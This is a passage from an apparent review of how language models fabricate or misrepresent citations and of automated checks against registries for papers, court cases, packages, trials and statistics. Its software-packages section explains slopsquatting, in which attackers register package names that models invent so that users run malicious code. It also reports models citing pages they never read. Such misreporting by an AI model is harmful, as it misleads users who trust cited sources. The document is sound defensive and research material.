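The main objection is that one bad reference may be weak evidence about the rest of a paper. A dental journal published an article in which ChatGPT had garbled a reference to a real preprint by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers. The journal corrected the reference, and a coauthor told Naddaf and Quill that the error had not affected the conclusions. Cabanac still thinks that a paper with hallucinated citations doesn't belong in the literature, and compares it to a plane with missing bolts. His comparison works better for references that support a paper's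 argument than for a garbled one in a list of background reading. Similarly, the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini would classify invented references as misconduct when they serve as data, as in a literature review.

Sanctions can also affect people who did nothing wrong. arXiv usually holds all coauthors responsible, although it makes an exception for people listed without their consent and would not suspend a collaboration of thousands. False alarms are more likely for authors who cite work in other languages, as ICLR's example of translated titles shows. An appeal helps wrongly accused authors only after the accusation has been made.

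Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) quotes research integrity experts who welcome arXiv's ban but doubt that anyone can enforce it at scale. An author who runs a free checker before submitting will rarely get caught, but will also have removed most of the fabricated references, which is much of the ban's purpose.

A more lenient rule that tolerated two fabricated references would excuse 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, asks whether conferences should retract papers with hallucinated references or let authors correct them. The best answer probably depends on whether the cited work exists. Rejection is reasonable when people have confirmed that it doesn't and the authors can't produce a copy. If the reference clearly points to a real work,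 as most of the false citations in the CiteAnchor study did, a correction fixes the problem, though an error as large as seven invented coauthors would still justify checking the paper's other references more closely.

### Deciding what to do with a flag

For each flag, an editor can let the reference pass, reject the paper, or have someone review the reference first. The best choice depends on four quantities:

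```
p = probability that the flagged reference is fabricated
M = harm from missing a fabrication
A = harm from wrongly accusing an author
t = cost of a review

expected cost of letting it pass:           p × M
expected cost of rejecting without review:  (1 − p) × A
cost of reviewing it first:                 t
```

The editor should choose the option with the smallest expected loss, measured in hours of work. Suppose the editor considers a missed fabrication as bad as losing 5 hours and a wrongful rejection as bad as losing 100, and that a review takes 15 minutes and gives the right answer. Two of the probabilities below are the precision of a typical good checker at different base rates, and the third is the *Lancet* study's estimate of the precision of its heavily filtered flags.

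| Probability that the flag is right | Let it pass | Reject without review | Review first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (base rate 0.013%) | 0.01 hours | 99.75 hours | 0.25 hours | Let it pass |
| 7.1% (base rate 0.4%) | 0.36 hours | 92.9 hours | 0.25 hours | Review |
| 91% (*Lancet* audit) | 4.55 hours | 9 hours | 0.25 hours | Review |

With these values, a review is worthwhile whenever the probability p is between 5% and 99.75%, so the editor should almost never reject a paper on the program's verdict alone. If a review leaves some doubt, p must be above A / (A + M), or about 95%, for rejection to be better than letting the reference pass. Before rejecting the paper, the editor can ask the authors for a copy of the cited work, which is easy to provide if it exists.

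If three people checked every flag, each flag would take 45 minutes and would need at least a 15% chance of being right, rather than 5%, to be worth reviewing. A flag with a 7.1% chance would then not be worth reviewing. It takes less time to have one person check each flag and bring in the other two only when that person thinks the reference is fabricated.

A large conference may not have time even for that. In the earlier example, 500,000 references at a base rate of 0.4% produced 26,800 flags, which would take 6,700 hours to review at 15 minutes each. Reviewers with 1,000 hours could check 4,000 flags. If they picked those at random, they would find only about 280 of the 1,900 flagged fabrications.

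Ranking the flags makes better use of reviewers' time. For Naddaf and Quill's analysis, the company Grounded AI scored more than 4,000 publications by how suspicious their references looked, and journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found at least one apparently non-existent reference in 65, found none in 22, and could not decide about 13. A conference could start with papers in which several references have no matching record even though every lookup finished, especially if the identifiers lead to other works. The program can retry unfinished lookups itself. When only a reference's authors or year conflict with the record, it can send the report to the paper's authors and ask for a correction. It can do the same with any flags that reviewers have no time to check, as long as no one is penalized for an unreviewed flag.

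## Court cases, software packages, clinical trials and official statistics

Courts faced invented references before scientific conferences did. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. A program can look up a court case, software package, clinical trial or official growth rate much as it looks up a paper. But the registries differ in who can add a record, so what a match proves also differs.

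### Court cases

American lawyers cite a decision by its volume and page in a reporter, a series of books that prints court decisions. For example, "576 U.S. 644" refers to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision on same-sex marriage, which begins on page 644 of volume 576 of the *United States Reports*. Only courts issue decisions, so nobody can add a case to a reporter by submitting a form.

A volume of court reports consists almost entirely of decisions, so an invented page number will usually fall inside a real decision. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". That page exists, but it is part of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A made-up citation can also match a real number in Westlaw, a commercial database. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as 2019 WL 1396975, which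 is the number of *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

A checker has to compare the names of the parties. It can be lenient about abbreviations, because a wrong citation normally leads to an unrelated case.

The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free lookup tool that covers 18.1 million citations. A program sends it a passage of text, and the tool finds the citations, corrects known typos in the reporter's abbreviation and looks up each one. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, it gives one of five codes for each citation:

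| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 200 | The citation is in the database |
| 404 | The form is valid, but the database has no such citation |
| 400 | No known reporter has that name, as in "33 Umbrella 422" |
| 300 | More than one decision fits |
| 429 | The tool did not look it up, because the request contained more than 250 citations |

Code 300 is needed because "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, and two of those reporters have a case at that citation. Code 429 means "not checked", so a program that treated every code except 200 as a missing case would report the 251st citation in a long brief as invented.

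The tool returns the name of the case it found, but its documentation doesn't describe any comparison with the name in the brief, so the program that called it has to make that comparison. Otherwise, any invented case with a real volume and page number will pass. The tool also ignores statutes and law journals.

Incomplete coverage can also lead a checker to reject real cases. LawNext's *LawDroid launches CiteCheck AI a fail safe against AI citation hallucinations* (2025) describes a trial of a commercial checker built on the same database. The checker caught the reviewer's made-up citations, but it gave the same rejection message for real cases that had only a Westlaw number. It also rejected real cases because the brief abbreviated a party's name, as in "U.S. Dep't of Justice". Many of the cases with only a Westlaw number are unpublished opinions, which Practice Source's *Two Solutions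 for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* describes as difficult and sometimes impossible to get without an expensive subscription. People who represent themselves are the least likely to have one, so they can't check such a citation or easily show that the case is real if a free checker flags it.

Liu and colleagues measured how often models invent court cases. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT's default model, released between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name belonged to a different case. The rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less famous.

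The same researchers tested models as citation checkers on 1,300 excerpts containing 4,499 citations, about a quarter of them faulty. GPT-5 with search tools did best, catching 82.8% of the errors, but its F1 score was 60.5%, which implies that about 48% of its flags were right. In ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer, that share would be lower. The search agent was reliable on non-existent cases and mismatched names. It was worst at detecting wrong page numbers within the right case, catching 18.2% of them, partly because page numbers are hard to find without paying for access.

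Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material in legal filings. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. A week earlier, Hicks put the number of cases involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Most of the others involve people without a lawyer.

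In May, Liu and colleagues described the number of affected filings as steadily growing. Charlotin's later figures fall from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which is plausible, but the counts for the latest quarters may still rise as more decisions come to light. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. It therefore can't show what share of all citations are fabricated, which is the base rate a checker needs.

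An existence check also doesn't show whether a real decision is still valid, since a higher court may have overturned it. Whether a source is still valid matters more in law than in most sciences, and commercial services called citators track this for court decisions. Free Law Project is building a free citator.

### Software packages

Programmers usually use some code written by others, which they install as packages from a registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package's name is its identifier, and a single command with that name downloads and installs it.

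A package registry lists every package that its standard install command can fetch by name, whereas no list of papers is complete. If PyPI has no package with the name a model gives, the install command fails, so a missing name is enough to reject the model's suggestion. A listed name shows very little, however. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) notes that anyone with an email address can register a name on PyPI, and that first uploads are not reviewed. An attacker can ask a model for code, collect the package names it invents and register harmful packages under them, which security researchers call *slopsquatting*. A programmer who then follows the model's advice runs the attacker's code, and checking that the package exists does not prevent this.

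In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall figure as 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names.

Churilov gave the 2024 study's prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. None of the five improved on the best model in the 2024 study, which scored 3.59%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, now does about as well as the commercial ones. The new models' training data may have included the prompts, which would make these rates too low.

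The ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names but the lowest share of answers containing one (2.15%), because it refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

Smaller models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages the models named did not exist. The figure would have been 32.3% if modules that come with Python, and so have no entry in the registry, had been counted as nonexistent.

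Churilov had made a similar mistake. Earlier versions of the paper compared names with package lists from 2025, which were out of date, and counted some correct code as wrong. Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. For example, a program that uses the package PyYAML contains the line "import yaml". The November 2026 version checked the names again:

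| What the candidate names turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Invented | 2,282 |
| Text that was not a package name, such as part of a file path | 696 |
| Names that the registry's rules forbid | 231 |
| Packages that existed before the model named them | 161 |
| Correct import names of real packages | 54 |
| Undetermined | 21 |

So a third of the candidates dropped out, but models used the import names repeatedly, so those names were much more frequent than you would expect from the table. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

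The new procedure is a good pattern for any live lookup. Each registry was queried in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and a name counted as absent only if all four answers agreed. Timeouts and server errors would have counted as "unknown", but none occurred in 14,821 requests.

Approximate matching is unnecessary for package names and would do harm. Of 104 names that all five models invented, 54 were a single edit away from a registered package. A title that close to a real one would count as a typo, but the install command uses the exact name it is given and would fetch whatever an attacker had registered under it.

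Attackers have so far registered few of these names. About six months after the models produced them, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the 25 to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

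A registration date can help expose such packages. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it is missing from the registry or was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, since the model can't have learned about it. This rule would catch a package that an attacker registered after the cutoff. It would also flag a legitimate new package that a model had found by searching the web, so it suits models that work from memory. *PackMonitor* describes a method that monitors package names as the model writes, to keep invented ones out altogether. Even a check this early can't help if it relies on the registry alone and an attacker has already registered the name. For more protection, a company can restrict its programmers to a list of reviewed packages.

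Some programming languages have no central list of package names. Go packages, for example, are identified by web addresses, mostly on the code-hosting site GitHub. The small models tested in *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) had learned to give GitHub addresses, but more than half of the ones they produced were invented.

### Trials, drugs and genes

The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, one of several medical registries that call for different checks. Each study there has an identifier, "NCT" followed by eight digits. The study's sponsor or lead investigator enters the record. Library staff review it for apparent errors before publishing it, but do not verify the study's scientific validity.

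The site lists more than half a million studies, but its numbers have passed 7 million, so fewer than one in ten numbers in the used range lead to a study. An invented trial number is thus much more likely to match no record than an invented PubMed number. A model may still attach one trial's real number to another trial's results, especially when a company has run several trials of the same drug. The record lists the drug, condition, sponsor and planned number of patients, so a program can compare these details with the model's claim.

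A matching record on ClinicalTrials.gov proves only that someone registered a plan for a trial. The trial may have stopped early or never enrolled anyone, so a program should also read the record's status field. A real trial may have no record there because it is older than the site, which opened in 2000, or because its sponsor used another country's registry. The World Health Organization has a search portal that combines many registries.

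Drug names need stricter matching than titles. WHO assigns each new substance a generic name with an ending that shows its type, such as "-mab" for antibodies, and a model can easily invent a convincing name by the same rule. The list is short and controlled, so a name missing from it is suspect unless it is a brand name or an experimental code. Real names can also be dangerously similar. Prednisone and prednisolone are different drugs, but their names are 83% similar by edit distance, enough to pass the 80% threshold used in one test of title matching. A program should require an exact match and refer anything else to a pharmacist.

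An invented gene symbol of three or four letters may well match a real gene's old alias. A committee approves one symbol for each human gene, but the symbols are only a few characters long, and older papers use many unofficial ones. "PSA" is an alias of two genes, KLK3 and NPEPPS. The committee also changes symbols. In 2020 it renamed MARCH1 to MARCHF1 because spreadsheets kept turning the old symbol into a date. A checker needs the list of former symbols and aliases, and should use the gene's full name or its number in the committee's database as a second field.

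A dose is harder to check than a name, because the right dose depends on the drug, the patient and the use. Models may also alter a dose even when given the right figure. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received an altered drug dosage and sometimes "corrected" it to yet another value.

### Official statistics

A claimed statistic matches an official record only if the place, date, unit and definition agree as well as the number. A growth rate of 5.7% is correct for some country in some year, as is almost any other rate between 0 and 6%, so finding the number alone isn't enough to confirm a claim. The World Bank's figure for the Philippines in 2024 comes from the series NY.GDP.MKTP.KD.ZG, which measures annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), adjusted for inflation. Growth without that adjustment, or growth over one quarter, would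 be a different number.

People seldom specify the provider or definition they want when they ask for a statistic. Tebrake (2025), in *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, takes the request "economic growth and inflation indicators for the G7 countries" and lists 20 providers that could answer it, from national statistical offices to Bloomberg, with several possible definitions. Statistical agencies also revise their figures, so a record has to include the edition it came from, because a number copied correctly in March may differ from the same agency's table in September.

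Agencies publish their own statistics, so entry is tightly controlled. A chatbot's agreement with the published figures is therefore valuable, but it isn't common. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tebrake and others asked ChatGPT 25 times for a table of the G7's growth rates from the Fund's *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) reports that 34% were correct for ten requests in one conversation, 17% for ten in separate conversations, and 14% for five made after the researchers had loaded the publication itself. With only five requests, the 14% must count parts of tables rather than whole ones, and it is weak evidence that loading the document did any harm, though doing so clearly didn't solve the problem. The Market Research Society (2025) asked several models a question about UK statistics and found that all the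 answers were plausible, but few were right and none repeatedly so.

In 2024, Google tried to connect its Gemma models to Data Commons, a collection of more than 250 billion data points from public agencies. The resulting models became known as DataGemma. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods. In the first, the researchers trained the model to write a short question next to each statistic it produced. A program turned the question into a query by picking out the variable, the place and words such as "highest", then showed the figure from Data Commons beside the model's own. The second method fetched whole tables before a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the answer.

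These are the results of the first method, for the cases where Data Commons returned a figure:

| | Smaller model (366 figures) | Larger model (114 figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Data Commons figure right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The figures from Data Commons were far better than the models' own, but about two in five were still wrong or irrelevant. Most of these errors were false matches, since the search often returned a related series when Data Commons lacked the right one. That would make the search a poor checker. By these percentages, the two models got about 37 figures right, and Data Commons supplied a wrong figure for 18 of them, so a program that flagged every disagreement as an error would have rejected about half of the models' correct figures.

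About three quarters of the questions got no answer, mainly because Data Commons lacked the data. Its coverage was much thinner outside the United States. With the second method, 99% of the statistics in the answers agreed with the retrieved tables, but only 72% to 76% of the conclusions drawn from them were sound. At most 29 of 101 answers used statistics from the tables. Google's own staff did much of the evaluation. The models are now two years old, but false matches and missing series would be problems for a newer model too.

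#### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, addresses the narrower problem of a model retrieving the right figure but writing a different one. Under the Proof-Carrying Numbers protocol, the database returns each figure with a code, and the model has to put that code in a tag around the number in its answer. The program that displays the answer looks up the figure for that code, compares it with the model's number and adds a mark if they agree. The model cannot produce the mark itself, even if it writes "verified" in its text.

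A rule chosen in advance determines how closely the numbers have to agree. Take the Philippine growth rate, which the database returned as 5.69201612823412:

| What the model writes | Rule: exact | Rule: two decimals | Rule: whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69, with the code | Flagged | Verified | Verified |
| 6, with the code | Flagged | Flagged | Verified |
| 6.4, with the code | Flagged | Flagged | Verified |
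| 5.69, without the code | No mark | No mark | No mark |

In Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote 5.69% under the exact rule, so the reader saw a warning next to an acceptable figure. The third row is more worrying because the program, as the paper defines rounding, rounds both numbers before comparing them, so 6.4 becomes 6 and passes. Rounding only the record, to as many decimals as the model wrote, would be safer. Other rules allow a margin of error if the text includes a word such as "about", or accept thousands in place of units. But the formula for thousands doesn't require the word "thousand", so 5.7 could pass for 5,700.

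The paper proves that the program never marks a number as verified unless the number satisfies the rule for some record. This follows almost directly from how the program works. The guarantee is limited because the rule compares values, not the words around them. If a model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.69% and attached the code for the Philippines, the program would still mark the figure as verified. The display program could reduce this risk by printing the country, year and series name from the record next to the number, so that readers can spot the mismatch.

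Numbers without a code stay unmarked, so the protocol's usefulness depends on how consistently the model tags numbers. The paper mentions early experiments in which models tagged "with reasonable recall" but gives no measurements. It also leaves ratios, totals and other calculated figures for later work.

#### Letting the database supply the figure

The IMF's own system goes further because the model never writes the number. In *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), the model translates a question into a structured query, which a program sends to the official agency's database, so the user gets the exact published figure. Szeider's tool for references divides the work the same way, and the same kind of error remains here. If the model queries the wrong series, the user gets an accurate copy of an irrelevant number. *StatGPT* therefore calls for better descriptions of each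 series, so that queries can be unambiguous.

Checking a finished sentence against a database is harder than filling in a figure, because the claim may involve a comparison or a total across many rows. *ClaimDB* (2026) tests whether models with access to a large database can determine if it supports a claim, contradicts it or can't settle it. Of 30 models, 17 chose correctly among these three answers less than 55% of the time. A program can reliably compare one number with one record, but more complicated claims require a model to work out which records matter, and current results don't justify much trust in that step.

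### What makes a registry suitable

The table compares these registries with Crossref's records of papers:

| Registry | Completeness | Who controls entry | How full the identifier space is | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (Crossref) | High for recent journal articles | Member publishers | Sparse overall, crowded within a publisher's pattern | Until the publisher deposits the record |
| Court cases (CourtListener) | Good for printed decisions, poor for unpublished ones | Courts issue the decisions | Crowded, since most pages belong to some decision | Until the printed volume assigns a page |
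| Packages (PyPI, npm) | Total for what the standard command can install | Anyone | Sparse, but many invented names are one edit from a real one | None |
| Clinical trials (ClinicalTrials.gov) | Good for recent trials, with others in foreign registries | Sponsors and investigators, with a basic review | Fewer than one in ten used | Registration may come before or after the start |
| Generic drug names | High for approved drugs | WHO | Sparse, with some very similar names | Experimental drugs may have only a code |
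| Human gene symbols | High, if former symbols and aliases are included | A naming committee | Crowded | Short, but symbols change |
| Official statistics | Uneven between countries and subjects | Statistical agencies | Full, since almost any number is right somewhere | Weeks to years, then revisions |

How much a missing record proves depends on how complete the registry is, while the weight of an existing record depends on who can add one. A package's absence from PyPI is excellent evidence against a claim that it is listed there, but its presence proves very little because almost anyone can upload a package. A figure published by a statistical agency is authoritative, though the lack of one seldom shows that a claim is false.

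When most possible identifiers are in use, an invented one can easily match a real record. A program can still catch the error if the record contains something else to compare, such as the parties to a case or the drug in a trial. Package records offer little of this protection. Whoever registers a package supplies its description and author, so an attacker can make them match any claim. Delays in adding new records are the easiest weakness to handle, because a program can mark very recent items as "not checked" and try them again later.

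By these standards, clinical trials are the most similar to papers, and court cases would be next if unpublished decisions were free to search. For statistics, it works better to have a program fetch the figure than to have it check the figure afterwards. Every package name is worth looking up, but the program should draw a conclusion only when the name is missing from the registry.

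## Checking whether the source supports the claim

A claim can misrepresent its source even when the reference passes every existence and field check. Authors made such mistakes long before chatbots existed. Researchers call them *quotation errors*, even when the author paraphrased the source.

In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations in medical journals contained an error and 11.9% a serious one. A serious error usually means the source doesn't support the claim at all. For example, some authors made firm statements about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the condition. Writing "42 patients" when the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients is a minor error.

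Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, updated the estimate with 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. The new rates are 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for serious ones. The overall rate is lower because the update corrects for a counting problem. Many of the studies had counted references instead of quotations, which inflates the error rate because an article cites each reference 1.56 times on average. The same correction lowers the rate in the 28 older studies to 17.0%, and the researchers found no improvement since the 1980s.

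One quotation in six is only a rough baseline, because a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The correction may also be too large, since the rate was 12.7% in the studies that needed it and 21.5% in the others.

### From a sentence to a verdict

An automated support check splits the text into single claims, fetches the cited source, finds the relevant passage, and judges whether the passage *entails* the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) are early systems that checked long answers claim by claim. SAFE searched the web but read only the snippets in the search results. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer checker that opens the full pages and PDFs.

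A program can split text at full stops, but one sentence may contain several claims. "The drug lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes in older adults" contains at least two, and it isn't clear whether "in older adults" applies to both. Fan and colleagues use a language model to separate the claims, so even the first step of the process isn't mechanical.

The checker also needs a rule for which sentences a citation covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed program that applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation only to the nearest claim. Both rules are mechanical, but the first requires a source to support more sentences, so more sentences are likely to fail the check.

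Fetching the source is mechanical when it works. To find the passage, the *HalluHard* checker cuts the source into blocks and keeps the roughly 1,500 words closest in meaning to the claim. This method is repeatable, but it can miss a limitation that appears 20 pages later. The last step, judging whether the text entails the claim, has no fixed rule, and current checkers use a language model for it.

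### A recommendation that nobody made

The authors of one published article ran three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies", and cited two papers. One was *What about N?*, a real 2011 paper about how many focus groups researchers use. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, include the case in a collection of real citation errors. A support check would go like this:

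1. **Claim.** *What about N?* recommends three focus groups. The other half of the sentence, that the authors ran three groups, describes their own work and needs no source.
2. **Source.** The full text is free online.
3. **Passage.** The paper examined 220 articles. The number of focus groups ranged from 1 to 96, with a mean of 8.4 and a median of 5.
4. **Verdict.** Not supported. The passage describes what researchers did, and doesn't recommend any number.

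A weak judge could easily get this wrong, because the passage is on the right subject and three is within the range. The passage can't rule out a recommendation elsewhere in the paper, so a careful judge needs the whole text. Here the conclusion settles the question, because it states that clear guidance is lacking and that precise recommendations are needed.

*What about N?* was cited in 205 articles that its authors later assessed. They found that 50.7% of the articles they included had treated its description as a norm, although they wrote that "in no part of our study did we recommend specific sample sizes".

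The second cited paper might still recommend three groups. A checker should therefore give a verdict for each source and another for the sentence.

### Evidence the checker can't reach

Many sources are behind paywalls. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked AI tools to find 102 known articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. When the researchers signed in to a university library, one coding agent found 82 of the articles, up from 42, and another found 79, up from 15. Some older articles were online only as scanned images, which a text search can't read. A support checker faces the same obstacles, and also has trouble when the evidence is a curve in a figure or a table that the PDF reader has scrambled.

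Some claims need more than one source. "Germany's rate is higher than Italy's" may cite one paper for each country, so neither citation supports the claim alone. *InsightRAG* (2026) therefore measures whether the sources together support a claim and whether each citation contributes to that support. "Most studies agree" is harder to check, because no set of passages can confirm it without a survey of the literature. In the study by Al Kalbani and colleagues, one tool reported "absolute consensus" on a point, although its instructions allowed this only if the sources demonstrated it.

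Claims that something is missing cause similar problems. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows its legal checker rejecting a claim that a contract does not address who owns intellectual property, because the cited clause is about sharing revenue. The claim may well be true, but no single clause could support it.

*CompareDR* (2026) gives its judge sensible instructions for several of these cases. A failed download does not count as a contradiction, a source that supports one part of a claim gives only partial support, and several sources may jointly support a claim if the judge doesn't have to supply a missing premise. The instructions also separate the verdict on the citation from the verdict on the fact, so finding a better source later doesn't change the verdict on a bad citation.

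### Nine kinds of misrepresentation

Liu, Zhou and colleagues sort citation errors into nine categories. Their dataset, VeriCite, contains 1,453 citations, 504 correct and 949 wrong, each paired with a passage from the cited work. Eight models had to put each citation into one of the nine categories or call it correct. These are the lowest and highest F1 scores when the models reasoned before answering:

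| Category | Example | Citations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | A paper on moth pheromones, cited for electronic devices | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Numeric error | 30% of participants becomes 50% | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | A treatment that had an effect becomes one that had none | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Entity error | DeepSeek becomes ChatGPT | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Tortured phrase | "Machine learning" becomes "device learning" | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
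| Over-generalization | A finding about Twitter becomes one about all social media | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Over-specific | A general finding becomes a narrow one | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial evidence | The source covers heart disease but not cancer | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | Errors that fit nowhere else | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |
| Correct | | 504 | 0.78–0.86 |

The models easily recognised a source that had nothing to do with the claim but had trouble when the claim was slightly broader or narrower than the finding. Reasoning before answering raised the average score across the categories by 13 points, with large gains on claims that were too broad or too narrow.

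A model can score low even when it notices an error, because putting the error in the wrong category also lowers its score. The categories also overlap. The dataset labels the focus-group case "over-specific", but "no evidence" would fit as well. Two annotators independently labelled small samples, and their *kappa* (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.76 on one sample and 0.63 on the other.

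Sometimes the model identified a discrepancy but still accepted the claim. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated that a dataset had 278 more annotations than an earlier one, then accepted a citation that gave the difference as 300. Many readers would also accept it, and whether they should depends on how strict the check is meant to be.

The paper also merges the nine error types into one "incorrect" class and reports much higher scores, but these scores contradict the table. Merging the errors can't change the score for correct citations, which was 0.86 for Qwen-3.6-Plus. Its average over the two classes could therefore be at most 0.93, but the paper reports 0.96. The same problem affects all eight models, so one set of figures must be wrong.

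Real citations are probably harder to check than the ones in this test. Annotators created most of the errors by altering correct citations. Each model also received the relevant passage, so the test doesn't cover fetching the source or finding the evidence in it.

### How often sources support models' answers

Web search has reduced invented references much more than it has reduced unsupported claims. Fan and colleagues wrote deliberately difficult questions and asked models to cite a source for every factual claim. These are the failure rates for questions about research papers:

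| Model | Reference wrong or missing | Source doesn't support the content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Fan and colleagues attribute part of the remaining problem to PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Checking only whether the cited sources exist would have found few faults in the answers GPT-5.2 gave with web search, although half of the claims lacked support.

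Onweller and colleagues found a similar gap in research reports by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. The share of supported claims fell as the models searched more, from 79% with at most two tool calls to 17% with up to 150 for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

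The paper suggests that too much material overwhelms the models, which is plausible, but the scoring may also contribute. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures, and the rule that one citation applies to every preceding uncited sentence could penalise longer reports.

Support was even rarer in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested three models on unsolved biomedical questions. Of the citations to real works, 41% of DeepSeek-V4's, 30% of Qwen3.6's and 4% of GLM-5.1's fully supported the claim. Counting partial support raises the figures to 87%, 80% and 43%. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they couldn't confirm details that appeared only in the body of a paper.

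Other tests give better results. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of research agents in which the cited pages supported 78% of claims for OpenAI's agent and 94% for Claude with search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on simple facts that had recently changed, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Every model had access to the same search results, and the cited page contradicted the answer in only 1.0% to 9.4% of cases. That figure leaves out cases where the page neither supported nor contradicted the answer.

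Walters and colleagues also found a likely cause, which is that models sometimes answer from search snippets without opening the pages they cite. For example, when asked whether Alex Chriss was still the head of PayPal, GPT-5.6 Luna searched once, opened no pages, answered yes and cited the company's website, although Chriss's successor had started five months earlier. Across all the models, citations contradicted the answer 6.4% of the time when the model had read only search snippets, and 2.3% when it cited a page that it had opened. Differences between the models may explain some of that gap, because the one that opened the fewest pages was also the least accurate.

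No single rate describes "AI citations", because these percentages depend heavily on the questions, the text the judge reads and the treatment of partial support. They also don't show how many claims are false. For example, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some claims unsupported by the cited pages were supported by other search results that the model had retrieved but not cited.

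### Exact quotation as a halfway measure

If a model has to quote the sentence it relies on, a program can check whether that sentence appears in the source. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 222 questions about heart disease, blood pressure and diabetes. Fourteen models answered from four clinical guidelines and attached a word-for-word quotation to each claim. A program then looked for the quotation in the cited section, allowing for differences in capitals and symbols and for an ellipsis in the middle. A language model judged whether the quotations supported every part of the claim.

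| Model | Claims with a confirmed quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

In most of its failures, Claude Opus 5 stated a detail that the quotation didn't cover. In one answer it advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. Less often, models made a recommendation stronger than the source did, applied it to a wider group of patients, or turned an association into a cause.

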